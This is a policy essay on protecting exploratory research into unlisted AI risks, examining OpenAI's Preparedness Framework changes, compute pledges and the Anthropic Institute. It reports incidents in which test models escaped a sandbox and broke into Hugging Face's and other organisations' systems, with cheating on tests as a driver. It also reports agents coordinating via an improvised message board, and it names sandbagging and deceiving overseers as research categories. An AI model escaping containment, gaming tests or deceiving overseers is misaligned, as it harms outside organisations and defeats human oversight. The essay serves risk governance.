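# Dedicated units and protected budgets for discovering new AI risks

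## What is proposed, and why exploratory work needs protection

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Government institutes run similar tests, and foundations pay researchers to improve them. Nearly all of this work concerns harms that somebody has already thought of. Some people propose that developers, government institutes and funders also set aside staff, money and computing power to look for harms that nobody has identified yet.

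The idea is hard to sustain in practice, though it is easy to agree with. Intelligence services, armed forces, food safety agencies and medicines regulators have all tried versions of it, and some of the units they created closed or gradually shifted to routine work. The reasons have more to do with how organisations reward people than with AI.

### Lists, tests and triggers

A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

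The developer first chooses its *tracked risks*, the categories of harm it tests for. For each one, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. It then tests its models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer must respond, for example by tightening security, restricting access or delaying release.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a capability threshold is a proxy for risk, not a measure of it. US aviation rules limit risk directly: failures that would prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers instead name a capability and treat its appearance as a warning.

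When a harm is missing from the list, there is no test for models to fail, no threshold for them to cross, and no official who must respond. The developer can therefore follow its framework fully without doing anything about the harm. A researcher who happens to discover it must persuade colleagues to spend time on it when they already have tests to finish before the next release.

An organisation can identify risks by copying from an existing catalogue or by asking experts and affected people open-ended questions. Catalogues reduce blind spots, but they can also give a false sense of completeness. Engineers have more systematic methods, such as the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a process and works out what would follow. This suits a chemical plant, whose purpose everyone knows, much better than a general-purpose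 model. Databases of past AI incidents help a little, but they rely largely on voluntary reports and so favour incidents that attracted publicity. Ziosi and colleagues therefore count identifying events with no historical precedent among the field's unsolved problems.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain why this is worse than ordinary uncertainty. When a company develops a new drug, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. An insurer in that position can model total losses up to time *t* as

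X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, the insurer needs a probability distribution for Z, and so needs some idea of what could go wrong. For advanced AI, analysts cannot write down the full set of events. Those that nobody has imagined drop out of the sum, and the estimate comes out too low without any sign that something is missing.

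Events in mid-2026 made the gap a current concern. In July, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April, as the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, recounts in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Researchers had anticipated such events in outline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the main driver, models cheating to score higher on a test, to behaviour that researchers had described a decade earlier. IST had run exercises in 2025 about an AI company losing control of a model, and in February 2026 it published a list of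 warning signs that included models acquiring resources without permission. But the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, holds that nobody predicted this specific behaviour and nobody could have. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes joining the independent investigation with a badly mistaken picture of the attack's scale and the agents' aims, even after the first public reports. The claim that nobody could have predicted the behaviour goes too far, because an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the breach. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what was happening. The breach also would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York, according to AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke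 into another company*.

Blanchette and Vaast then called for more foresight. In *Cyber attacks?* (2026), they wanted developers to use any slowdown in AI progress to build "anticipatory thinking" into testing and governance, instead of fixing each weakness only after it has caused a problem. In October, they went further in *With AI, 'We Didn't Expect This' Won't Cut It* (2026), arguing that companies have a duty to anticipate all possible scenarios, including cyberattacks and bioterrorism. No company could meet that duty. Both examples are also already standard entries on developers' lists of risks, which shows how even a call for wider imagination can fall back on known threats.

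*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide that advises policymakers to make society more resilient when nobody can estimate probabilities. The guide recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and keeping the capacity to adapt. Resilience is a serious competitor for the same funding, because a backup power supply helps whether or not anyone foresaw the cause of the blackout. But discovery is still needed, because somebody has to notice that a new kind of harm has begun and identify which weaknesses it exploits.

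### What an organisation would set aside

The search for new risks covers two activities. *Horizon scanning* is the systematic search for early signs of developments that an organisation does not yet track. It consists mostly of reading, interviewing and sorting. *Open exploration* is risk research that does not take its topic from a list of known threats. In AI, it usually means running experiments on models.

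For a developer, the proposal is a team that is free to study any hazard the safety framework leaves out. OpenAI's framework already provides for a search for "unknown unknowns". Such a team can work with unreleased models, which hardly anyone outside the company can do. Its weakness is that the company always has another obvious use for the team's time, usually on work with a launch date.

A government safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would instead keep a group whose work does not depend on ministers' current concerns. The group could compare models from several companies and notice patterns that no single company would see, but only as far as the companies give it access.

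For funders, the proposal is to reserve a share of grant money for questions that no call for proposals covers. Funders see the least of what happens inside companies, but they can back many small projects at once. The arithmetic below shows how much that helps.

Carpenter and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme of this kind, though they do not specify which organisations would run it. Standing teams would write detailed stories of catastrophes that have not happened, a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate their probabilities and losses, and the two groups would repeat the exercise indefinitely. The scheme is modelled on an existing American terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 required insurers to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb containing caesium-137 went off at a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Carpenter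 and colleagues want the writers to be independent of the underwriters. One plausible reason is that writers who also had to defend probabilities would prefer stories whose probabilities are easy to defend.

Supporters of all these schemes talk about "protecting" the work, which can mean several things. A *ring-fence* is a rule that stops managers from moving staff, money or computing power to other uses, and each of these needs its own rule. A unit may have a budget but no permanent posts, so its staff are on loan and return to their usual teams at the first emergency. Or it may have posts and a budget but no *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train, run and study models. Its staff can then write about what a model might do, but they can't run experiments to find out.

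Researchers' choice of topic and the unit's reporting line also need protection, and no budget line covers either. The reporting line matters because whoever supervises the head of the unit hears its bad news first and also writes the head's performance review. An outsider can check whether an organisation provided the posts, dollars and chip-hours it promised by counting them, but it is much harder to check whether researchers were free to choose their own questions.

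### Why organisations drift towards the familiar

The standard account of the problem is a 1991 paper by the organisation theorist James March, "Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning". Exploitation means refining and using what an organisation already knows how to do, while exploration means searching for alternatives. The returns to exploitation come sooner, are more certain, and fall closer to the people who did the work. An organisation that learns from feedback will therefore get better at exploitation more quickly than at exploration, which makes further exploitation more attractive. March argued that this cycle serves an organisation well in the short run but can ruin it in the long run.

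Exploratory work can be neglected even when nobody is foolish or hostile to it. A researcher who spends a few months improving a test for biological weapons knowledge can have a better test by the next model release, and a colleague is waiting to use it. If the same researcher spent those months looking for an unlisted hazard, they would probably have nothing to show, and if they did find something, there would not yet be a team responsible for handling it.

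March also built a small computer simulation that is relevant to what happens to explorers after an organisation hires them. In it, members gradually adopt the organisation's shared beliefs, and those beliefs are updated from members whose beliefs fit reality better than the shared ones do. When members adopted the shared beliefs quickly, the organisation ended up knowing less, because newcomers conformed before anyone could learn from their differences. Moderate staff turnover helped because it kept bringing in people who had not yet conformed.

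The model is highly stylised and contains no data about actual research units, but it describes a mechanism behind *capture by existing priorities*, the process by which an exploratory unit comes to work on what its organisation already cares about. Capture can happen without an order from above, because researchers like to be useful, their colleagues ask about known problems, and promotion committees understand those problems.

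### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.

Suppose a researcher on tracked risks produces a result with probability 0.5 in any quarter, and each result is worth 1 unit. An explorer produces a result with probability only 0.02 a quarter, but it is worth 50 units. The expected values per quarter are

- tracked risks: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units
- exploration: 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit

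So exploring is twice as good an investment. But if an organisation reviews a team of two explorers after a year, the team will have made eight attempts, one per person per quarter, and the chance that all eight failed is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. After three years and 24 attempts, the chance of having found nothing is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. The team needs roughly four and a half years before it is more likely than not to have found anything.

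Two researchers working on tracked risks, meanwhile, have a 99.6% chance of producing at least one result in their first year. A manager who compares the two teams every December and closes the less productive one will close the better investment about 85% of the time.

A larger group is much less likely to find nothing. Ten explorers have a 45% chance of finding nothing in the first year and only a 9% chance of finding nothing in three years. Several organisations with two explorers each could therefore sensibly pool their results and judge them together, though each on its own will be tempted to give up.

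The example assumes that everyone knows the explorers' odds, but a reviewer does not. A team that finds nothing might simply be useless. Suppose the reviewer starts out 80% confident that the team has the odds above and otherwise thinks it will never find anything. By Bayes' rule, a year without a discovery should lower that confidence only to 77%, and three years to 71%. Exploring remains the better bet as long as confidence stays above 50%, and on these numbers it would take between eight and nine years without a discovery to fall that far. But a reviewer who starts at 55% should give up after five quarters without one. The case for long protection thus depends heavily on how good the team looked at the outset, because a lack of discoveries reveals so little about its ability. Protection will also shelter a bad team for as long as a good one, unless somebody judges the work by something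 other than its discoveries.

### Four ways to fail and five questions

An exploratory unit can be diverted, starved or closed. A diverted unit keeps its name, staff and budget but works on known topics. From outside it may look healthier than before, because it now produces results every quarter. A starved unit stays on the organisation chart, but its vacancies go unfilled and its experiments wait behind everyone else's. Closure is at least recorded, with a date.

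The unit can also be *heard and ignored*. It finds and reports a *signal*, meaning information strong enough to justify investigating a possible new hazard but too weak to prove one, and nobody acts. The usual remedy is a *duty to respond*, a rule that named officials must answer a finding, generally by a deadline. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI adopted something close to this for its monitoring systems: on the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule covers misbehaviour the monitors can already recognise, so a puzzling observation like the one the team made in May would need a separate rule.

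The remedies can work against each other. A protected budget keeps a unit funded, but it does not stop the unit from being diverted to other work and may even make that diversion easier to accept. Distance from management lets a unit choose its own topics, but it also makes it easier for management to leave the unit's reports unread.

Five questions bring these differences out, and they apply as well to a spy agency or a medicines regulator as to an AI company:

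1. **Who chose the unit's topics?** A unit whose topics come from the people already running the tests will probably end up helping with the tests.
2. **Who controlled its money?** This includes posts and compute, and the power to take them back halfway through a year.
3. **Whom did it report to?** A single powerful patron can protect a unit for decades, and can also retire.
4. **Did anyone have to answer its findings?** Permission to speak to senior people is a much weaker thing than a right to a reply.
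5. **How did its overseers judge success?** If they counted discoveries per year, the worked example gives a fair idea of how long the unit would have lasted.

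## OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns" and what other developers do

In December 2023, OpenAI promised in the first version of its safety framework to look for catastrophic risks that nobody had listed. It dropped the promise from the second version sixteen months later. Both versions are public, so outsiders can compare the promise with what replaced it.

### The promise of December 2023

In autumn 2023, shortly before the UK government's summit on AI safety, OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists four risks for the team to work on: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. In a statement to the US Senate, Madry also described a "dedicated workstream" for risks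 that the company might not yet realise it should be tracking.

That workstream became one of the five main elements of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The company conceded that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It had drawn up the list by looking for the smallest set of tripwires that would cover every catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision. A few tripwires can cover many scenarios, but this method can't cover one that none of the staff thought of. The search for unknown unknowns was supposed to find the scenarios they had missed.

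In practice, the search was horizon scanning, which meant continually asking whether the list needed a new category, keeping up with research, and watching how people misused OpenAI's products. OpenAI did not commit anyone to open exploration, such as running experiments on a model to look for unlisted hazards.

Madry relied on observation because he thought some unknown unknowns would never occur to people sitting in a room and thinking, however clever they were. He argued in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk from the same period, that a company learns of these when many people use a model in ways its makers did not expect. That is plausible, but it means discovering some hazards only after release, when the harm may already have begun. Watching users also does little to reveal hazards that arise inside the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were unreleased,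 so watching customers would not have given warning of them.

### How a new risk could get onto the list

OpenAI set out the route in some detail:

1. The Preparedness team makes the case for a new category in its monthly report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, to the company's leadership and to the board. The case contains proposed wording for the framework and the evidence for and against the change.
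2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee with members from across the company, assesses the case. Its chair passes it to leadership with suggested next steps.
3. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides.
4. The board can review the decision and reverse it.

Other teams could also propose changes, and the Preparedness team could ask for a faster review of a severe risk that was developing quickly.

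On paper this is a good route. The board received the report directly each month, so executives could not quietly withhold bad news. The advisory group had to assess every case, which was in effect a duty to respond, though without a deadline. Leadership still held most of the power. It appointed the group's members and chair in consultation with the board, and it could make decisions without the group. OpenAI said explicitly that the group could not "filibuster".

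The difficulty comes before step 1, because adding a category required someone to draft its wording and work out how to grade it from "low" to "critical". A researcher who has only seen a model do something odd in a handful of transcripts cannot do either, and building a case from that evidence might take months of experiments. OpenAI left that work to the Preparedness team, whose duties included monitoring for unknown unknowns and making the case for new categories.

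But OpenAI named no staff, budget or compute for the workstream. The team also had to design and run evaluations, update the scorecard, forecast risks, write the monthly report and manage safety drills. It had to repeat its evaluations often enough to catch any real change in a model's abilities, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Unlike these tasks, the search for unknown risks had no dates attached and no one waiting for the results. By contrast, OpenAI said in the same year that it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by June to a different team, Superalignment.

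In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi was pleased with the document overall and said it exceeded expectations, but found parts of it very vague and thought it relied on people honouring its spirit. The unknown-unknowns workstream relied on people doing so more than most of the framework did.

### Scoring a risk that nobody has found

The framework included a sample scorecard, with one row for each of the four tracked risks and a fifth for "Unknown Unknowns". OpenAI rated the fifth row "Low" both before and after safeguards. The company labelled the whole scorecard as illustrative, so these ratings were not findings about a real model.

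For the other four rows, OpenAI defined each level and gave several examples of test results that would justify the rating. It gave no definitions or examples for unknown unknowns, and it is hard to see how it could have, since a test needs a hazard to test for. The row stays at "Low" if the team searches and finds nothing, and it returns to "Low" if the team finds something, because the hazard is then known and moves to a row of its own. The rating therefore means only that nobody has found anything yet, and it would be the same if nobody had looked. The second "Low", for the risk left over after safeguards, is even odder, because it is unclear which hazard the safeguards would address.

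A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to catch a hazard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 30% chance of carrying a serious unlisted hazard, and a cursory search with a 10% chance of catching such a hazard finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model carries one falls only to about 28%. If the search had been good enough to catch the hazard 80% of the time, the chance would have fallen to about 8%. The scorecard would show "Low" in both cases. A more useful row would have included how many people searched, for how long, on which models, and which observations they still could not explain.

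One way to make sense of a score for unknown unknowns is to treat it as a judgement of the model's general capability, since a more capable model can do more things that nobody foresaw. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, took roughly this approach and rated GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, at 2.2 for unknown unknowns on a scale where 1 is "Low" and 4 is "Critical". It was the highest of the blogger's five scores for that model. But if the score measures general capability, it should rise with every new generation of models, and "Low" is a strange default. The score would also have had to reach "High" to delay a release, and nobody had defined "High".

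### A contest to find new risks

OpenAI did one well-documented piece of work under the heading of unknown unknowns, the Preparedness Challenge. It opened this public contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse of AI when it announced its Preparedness team. OpenAI offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models, and hoped to recruit some of the best entrants.

OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage, and clarity. Most of these criteria favour ideas already developed in detail. A clear entry with a working demonstration of a fairly familiar attack could easily beat a strange idea that its author could only half explain, and the ten winners did combine their ideas with proofs of concept.

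OpenAI published nine of the winning topics. They included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, causing plane crashes by interfering with radio frequencies, tampering with patients' medical doses, finding targets for blackmail, and running ransomware attacks at scale. Some of these are specific and alarming, but several are new targets for a kind of attack that OpenAI already tracked. Ransomware is plainly a cyberattack, and the aviation and dosage scenarios may well be too. The financial crisis and the blackmail scheme are more plausibly outside the list.

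About 70% of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, for example in radicalising people online or influencing politics. Persuasion was already on OpenAI's list, and it came first among the four risks in the announcement inviting people to enter, which may have steered some of them. People were also discussing the subject publicly. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as expecting superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

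The contest was a poor way to search for unlisted risks, but it was more informative as an opinion poll because it showed that hundreds of entrants mostly worried about the same thing. OpenAI said the exercise had helped it find new types of risk, which it did not name, and that it was studying persuasion. The rules asked only about misuse, so they excluded harm that a model caused on its own initiative.

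### The rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the section on unknown unknowns, along with the scorecard row and the monthly report. The company now tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to be added. The criteria look reasonable for deciding which known risks deserve the most attention, but they are much harder for a newly noticed hazard to meet.

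| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The difficulty for a newly noticed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm | Investigators may work out the path last |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm, which OpenAI can build or adopt | Few people build a test for something without a name |
| Severe | A plausible story in which thousands die or suffer grave injury, or losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars | The early evidence may be a few odd cases |
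| Net new | An outcome out of reach with the tools of about 2021 | Little difficulty, if AI really is the cause |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly put right | Slow harms fail unless they are also irreversible |

Read generously, the requirement that a risk be "measurable" is mild, since OpenAI only has to be *able* to construct a test. But the test must closely track the potential for severe harm, and to know whether it does, somebody must already understand how the harm comes about. That takes research, and busy companies tend to spend research time on risks already on the list. A new hazard can therefore stay off the list for a long time without anyone having decided to ignore it.

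OpenAI provided a partial way out. It created five *Research Categories*, for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm:

- long-range autonomy, where a model carries out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, where a model performs differently under test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, spreads and gathers resources
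- undermining safeguards, where a model deceives its overseers or sabotages the controls on it
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

For each Research Category, OpenAI promised to develop its account of how harm could occur, improve measurement, and share summaries with the public where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results periodically. The list has grown since 2023, when sandbagging and undermining safeguards did not have their own headings. OpenAI can still track a hazard that nobody can yet measure by keeping it in a Research Category until someone works out how to test for it.

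But OpenAI must name and define a hazard, and judge that it could lead to severe harm, before listing it as a Research Category. In place of the workstream, the company now describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and signals and on comments from outside experts, with a review of the framework at least once a year. The 2025 document doesn't give anyone the specific task of looking for unlisted risks. It makes leadership responsible for "resourcing" the framework but specifies no amounts, and the same leadership decides whether to release each model.

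For example, in late May 2026 an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. It is not obvious what a test for this would measure, whether the number of messages, how well the agents coordinated, or something else, so it would have been hard to fit the second criterion as a separate risk. The team could have classified it under "undermining safeguards", perhaps correctly, but such broad categories make it easy to classify a surprise without asking whether it is something new.

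### Whether the old workstream was worth keeping

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the criteria as a way to identify which capabilities the company should prioritize preparing for in advance. In the framework itself, the company argued that experience had clarified how to set priorities, and that more capable models would need safeguards that take a lot of planning. These reasons support keeping a short list, but OpenAI gave no reason in the framework for giving up the search for additions to it. Its log of twelve key changes omits the removal of the workstream, and thezvi warned readers not to rely on that log because it was incomplete.

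There is a reasonable argument that the workstream never made sense and that OpenAI lost nothing by removing it. An unknown risk has no test, threshold or response, so including one in the framework could only add an empty row and give the appearance of coverage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the second version, finds its structure more sensible than that of the first and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also concludes that the sections on safeguards leave the level of assurance so open that the framework is not much of a commitment.

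thezvi takes the opposite view of the removal. The new approach, the blogger writes, amounts to revising the framework once unknown risks become known, when the whole point had been to treat them as a threat before anyone could identify them. A developer that defends only against attacks it can describe in detail will fail, on this argument, against a system that is good at finding moves its developers did not think of.

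These positions are more compatible than they seem. OpenAI was right to remove the scorecard row, for the reasons given above, but it could have kept the team's duty to search and its monthly reporting to the board, which were unrelated to the row's defects. The duty had no staff or budget attached, so the team may have done very little searching. If so, OpenAI lost little by dropping these provisions, and the 2025 rewrite mostly brought the text into line with practice.

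### Persuasion leaves the list and comes back

OpenAI did not make persuasion even a Research Category in 2025, although 70% of the contest's entrants had stressed that risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not say which one it failed. It added that it already banned the use of its products for political manipulation and investigated misuse, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

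thezvi could find only one candidate, the rule that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and argued that persuasion might well satisfy it. People whom a model has persuaded may not want anyone to undo the effect. The 2023 framework had defined "critical" persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. If a model could do that, it might also convince people that it could not.

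The strength of this objection depends on the level of ability. For ordinary influence operations, OpenAI has a fair point, since investigators can find and close the accounts behind them, and a test before release would give little information about who will run a campaign. At the "critical" level, the objection seems right to me only in that waiting for society to respond is a bad plan when the people who must respond are the ones being influenced.

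OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, thirteen months after the rewrite. The framework covers four "systemic risks": cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

OpenAI wrote this document to meet legal duties, chiefly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Every signatory to the EU code must assess four risks, the same four that OpenAI adopted. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, one of those four, but it explains other parts of the document, such as the threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the one in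 OpenAI's own framework.

So European law explains why manipulation is back on a list, and OpenAI's choice of list is further evidence of this. The company included manipulation in the new document but did not restore persuasion to the Preparedness Framework, which it said remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The law has had less effect on what the company measures. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats its earlier view that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

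The document also changes who can propose a new risk. In 2023, any team could send a case to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the governance framework, proposals must come from that group, executive leadership, or one of five senior officials, such as the head of Preparedness or the general counsel. The legal department oversees the process. Board members oversee material changes, and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days, which makes the process more open. But a junior researcher who notices something puzzling now has to persuade a senior colleague to take it up.

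### Who would look for new risks at OpenAI now

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI denied the report. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

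The two sides disagree about whether a team still exists, but they agree that senior staff divide the work by subject. The three subjects OpenAI named are the three tracked risks in its 2025 framework. No one below the head of safety is clearly responsible for a hazard outside those three. Constantin makes the related point that no single team now has a complete view.

OpenAI has since said that it will revise the framework again, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current version. Its announced changes concern monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and security. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports one change that could help with discovery, which is that the company is putting more compute into understanding how its systems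 reason and act. Researchers who study a model's reasoning for its own sake are more likely to find something unexpected than researchers who run a fixed test, though they may not have the freedom to follow it up. In *Path to Astra*, on September 1, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework, under which its Astra model became the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

### How other developers compare

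OpenAI's retreat left it similar to most other developers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on risk categories chosen in advance and set out no process for detecting new threats.

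Developers scored somewhat better on the wider task of risk identification, which also includes classifying known risks and modelling how they lead to harm, with a median of 16%. A hypothetical company that matched the best practice among developers on every criterion would have scored 47%. In risk governance it would have scored 75%, so developers have more good examples to copy when they design committees than when they look for new risks.

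Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments. A developer might explore widely without mentioning it, or promise a search and not carry it out, as OpenAI's 2023 framework would have allowed. The scores also involve judgement. Written commitments still matter because an exploratory team can cite them when a manager wants its staff for something else. The assessment found little other protection of that kind. The median score for a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

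A developer can add a risk to its list because of its research, as Google DeepMind did. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The company based the threshold on its own earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people, having worked on ways to measure a risk that was hard to measure. The EU code was already public and may also have played a part.

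In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner. The levels cover known kinds of danger, and although they could reveal something unexpected, they are not a search for new kinds. Flynn and colleagues also mention "systematic risk identification" as part of the company's assessments, but they don't assign staff or money to it in the announcement.

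### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic has created something closer to a standing unit. In March 2026 it launched the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder, who became the company's Head of Public Benefit. The institute's job is to tell the public what Anthropic learns about the challenges of powerful AI and to work with outsiders on the risks. One of its opening questions is what threats AI will "magnify or introduce", and the threats AI introduces could include ones that nobody has listed.

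The institute began with about 30 people from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, the Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team follows its effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic also hired the economist Anton Korinek and Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, who was hired to lead work on the rule of law. It planned more teams to work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will interact with the legal system.

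This breadth is an advantage because an economist and a security researcher will notice different things in the same model, and the Societal Impacts team can see patterns of use that nobody designed a test for. Newcomers who have not yet absorbed the company's views also help, as they did in March's simulation.

The Frontier Red Team shows how easily such a unit can return to known risks. Anthropic describes the team's job broadly, as finding the outermost limits of current systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as studying cybersecurity risks, and cites a project in which the team used Claude to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox's code and then tested whether Claude could exploit them. This was useful work on a risk that nearly every developer already tracks. One project does not establish how the team spends its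 time, but a company can easily see the value of this kind of work.

The three teams report to a co-founder, who is well placed to protect them, but they would be exposed if that person left. Anthropic also kept the institute separate from its Public Policy organisation, led by Sarah Heck, which works on subjects where the company already has defined priorities. That separation should make it easier for researchers to reach conclusions the company has not already adopted.

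Anthropic made looser commitments on funding and on responding to findings. It announced no protected posts, budget or compute for the institute. It said that what the institute learns will inform how the company acts, but it named no official who must respond to a finding and set no deadline. It did promise that the institute would report candidly to the public. Publication can put pressure on a company that ignores its own researchers, provided the researchers decide what to publish, but the announcement leaves open who makes that decision.

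## Promises of a fixed share of computing power for safety

Researchers who run experiments on AI models compete for chips with everyone else at an AI company. The company can protect their supply by promising safety research a fixed share of its compute. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, but the team that expected the compute lasted less than a year. When OpenAI announced its search for "unknown unknowns" in December 2023, it didn't commit any compute to it.

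### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and then scale up the researcher's work with vast amounts of compute, so the plan depended on having that compute.

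OpenAI stated the promise twice in its announcement, in slightly different words. It first said it was starting a new team and dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". It later said it would dedicate the 20% over the next four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its chief bet on the problem and expected many other teams to contribute.

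The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. OpenAI did not say whether "secured" covered only chips it was already using or also chips on order. The difference could be large. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic reports buying most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips.

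Many readers missed the limit. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike's tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and the South China Morning Post's headline said the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

The schedule was also unclear. One person familiar with the team's work said that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

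OpenAI also named no one who could enforce the promise. Its executives allocated the chips, and only they had the figures that would show whether they had kept the promise.

### How much "20% over four years" could mean

Suppose OpenAI's chips could deliver 100 units of compute a year when it made the promise, and that capacity then tripled every year. The 100 units are invented, but *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives this growth rate for OpenAI's spending on compute. OpenAI would have 100 units in the first year, then 300, 900 and 2,700, for a total of 4,000 over four years. The table shows how much safety researchers would receive under four readings of the promise.

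| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 level every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 level every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 level for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

The most generous reading would give the researchers 40 times as much computing power as either of the last two. Only the first reading matches what most people would understand by "20% of compute", and OpenAI's wording rules it out. On the narrowest readings, OpenAI could have given the researchers nothing for three years and then met its full commitment with less than three days of its fourth-year capacity.

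The last two rows have equal totals, but the last row is worse for a research team. A team with one unit a year can't run the experiments it needs to learn how to use 17 units, and its best people may have left by the time it gets them.

### What the team received

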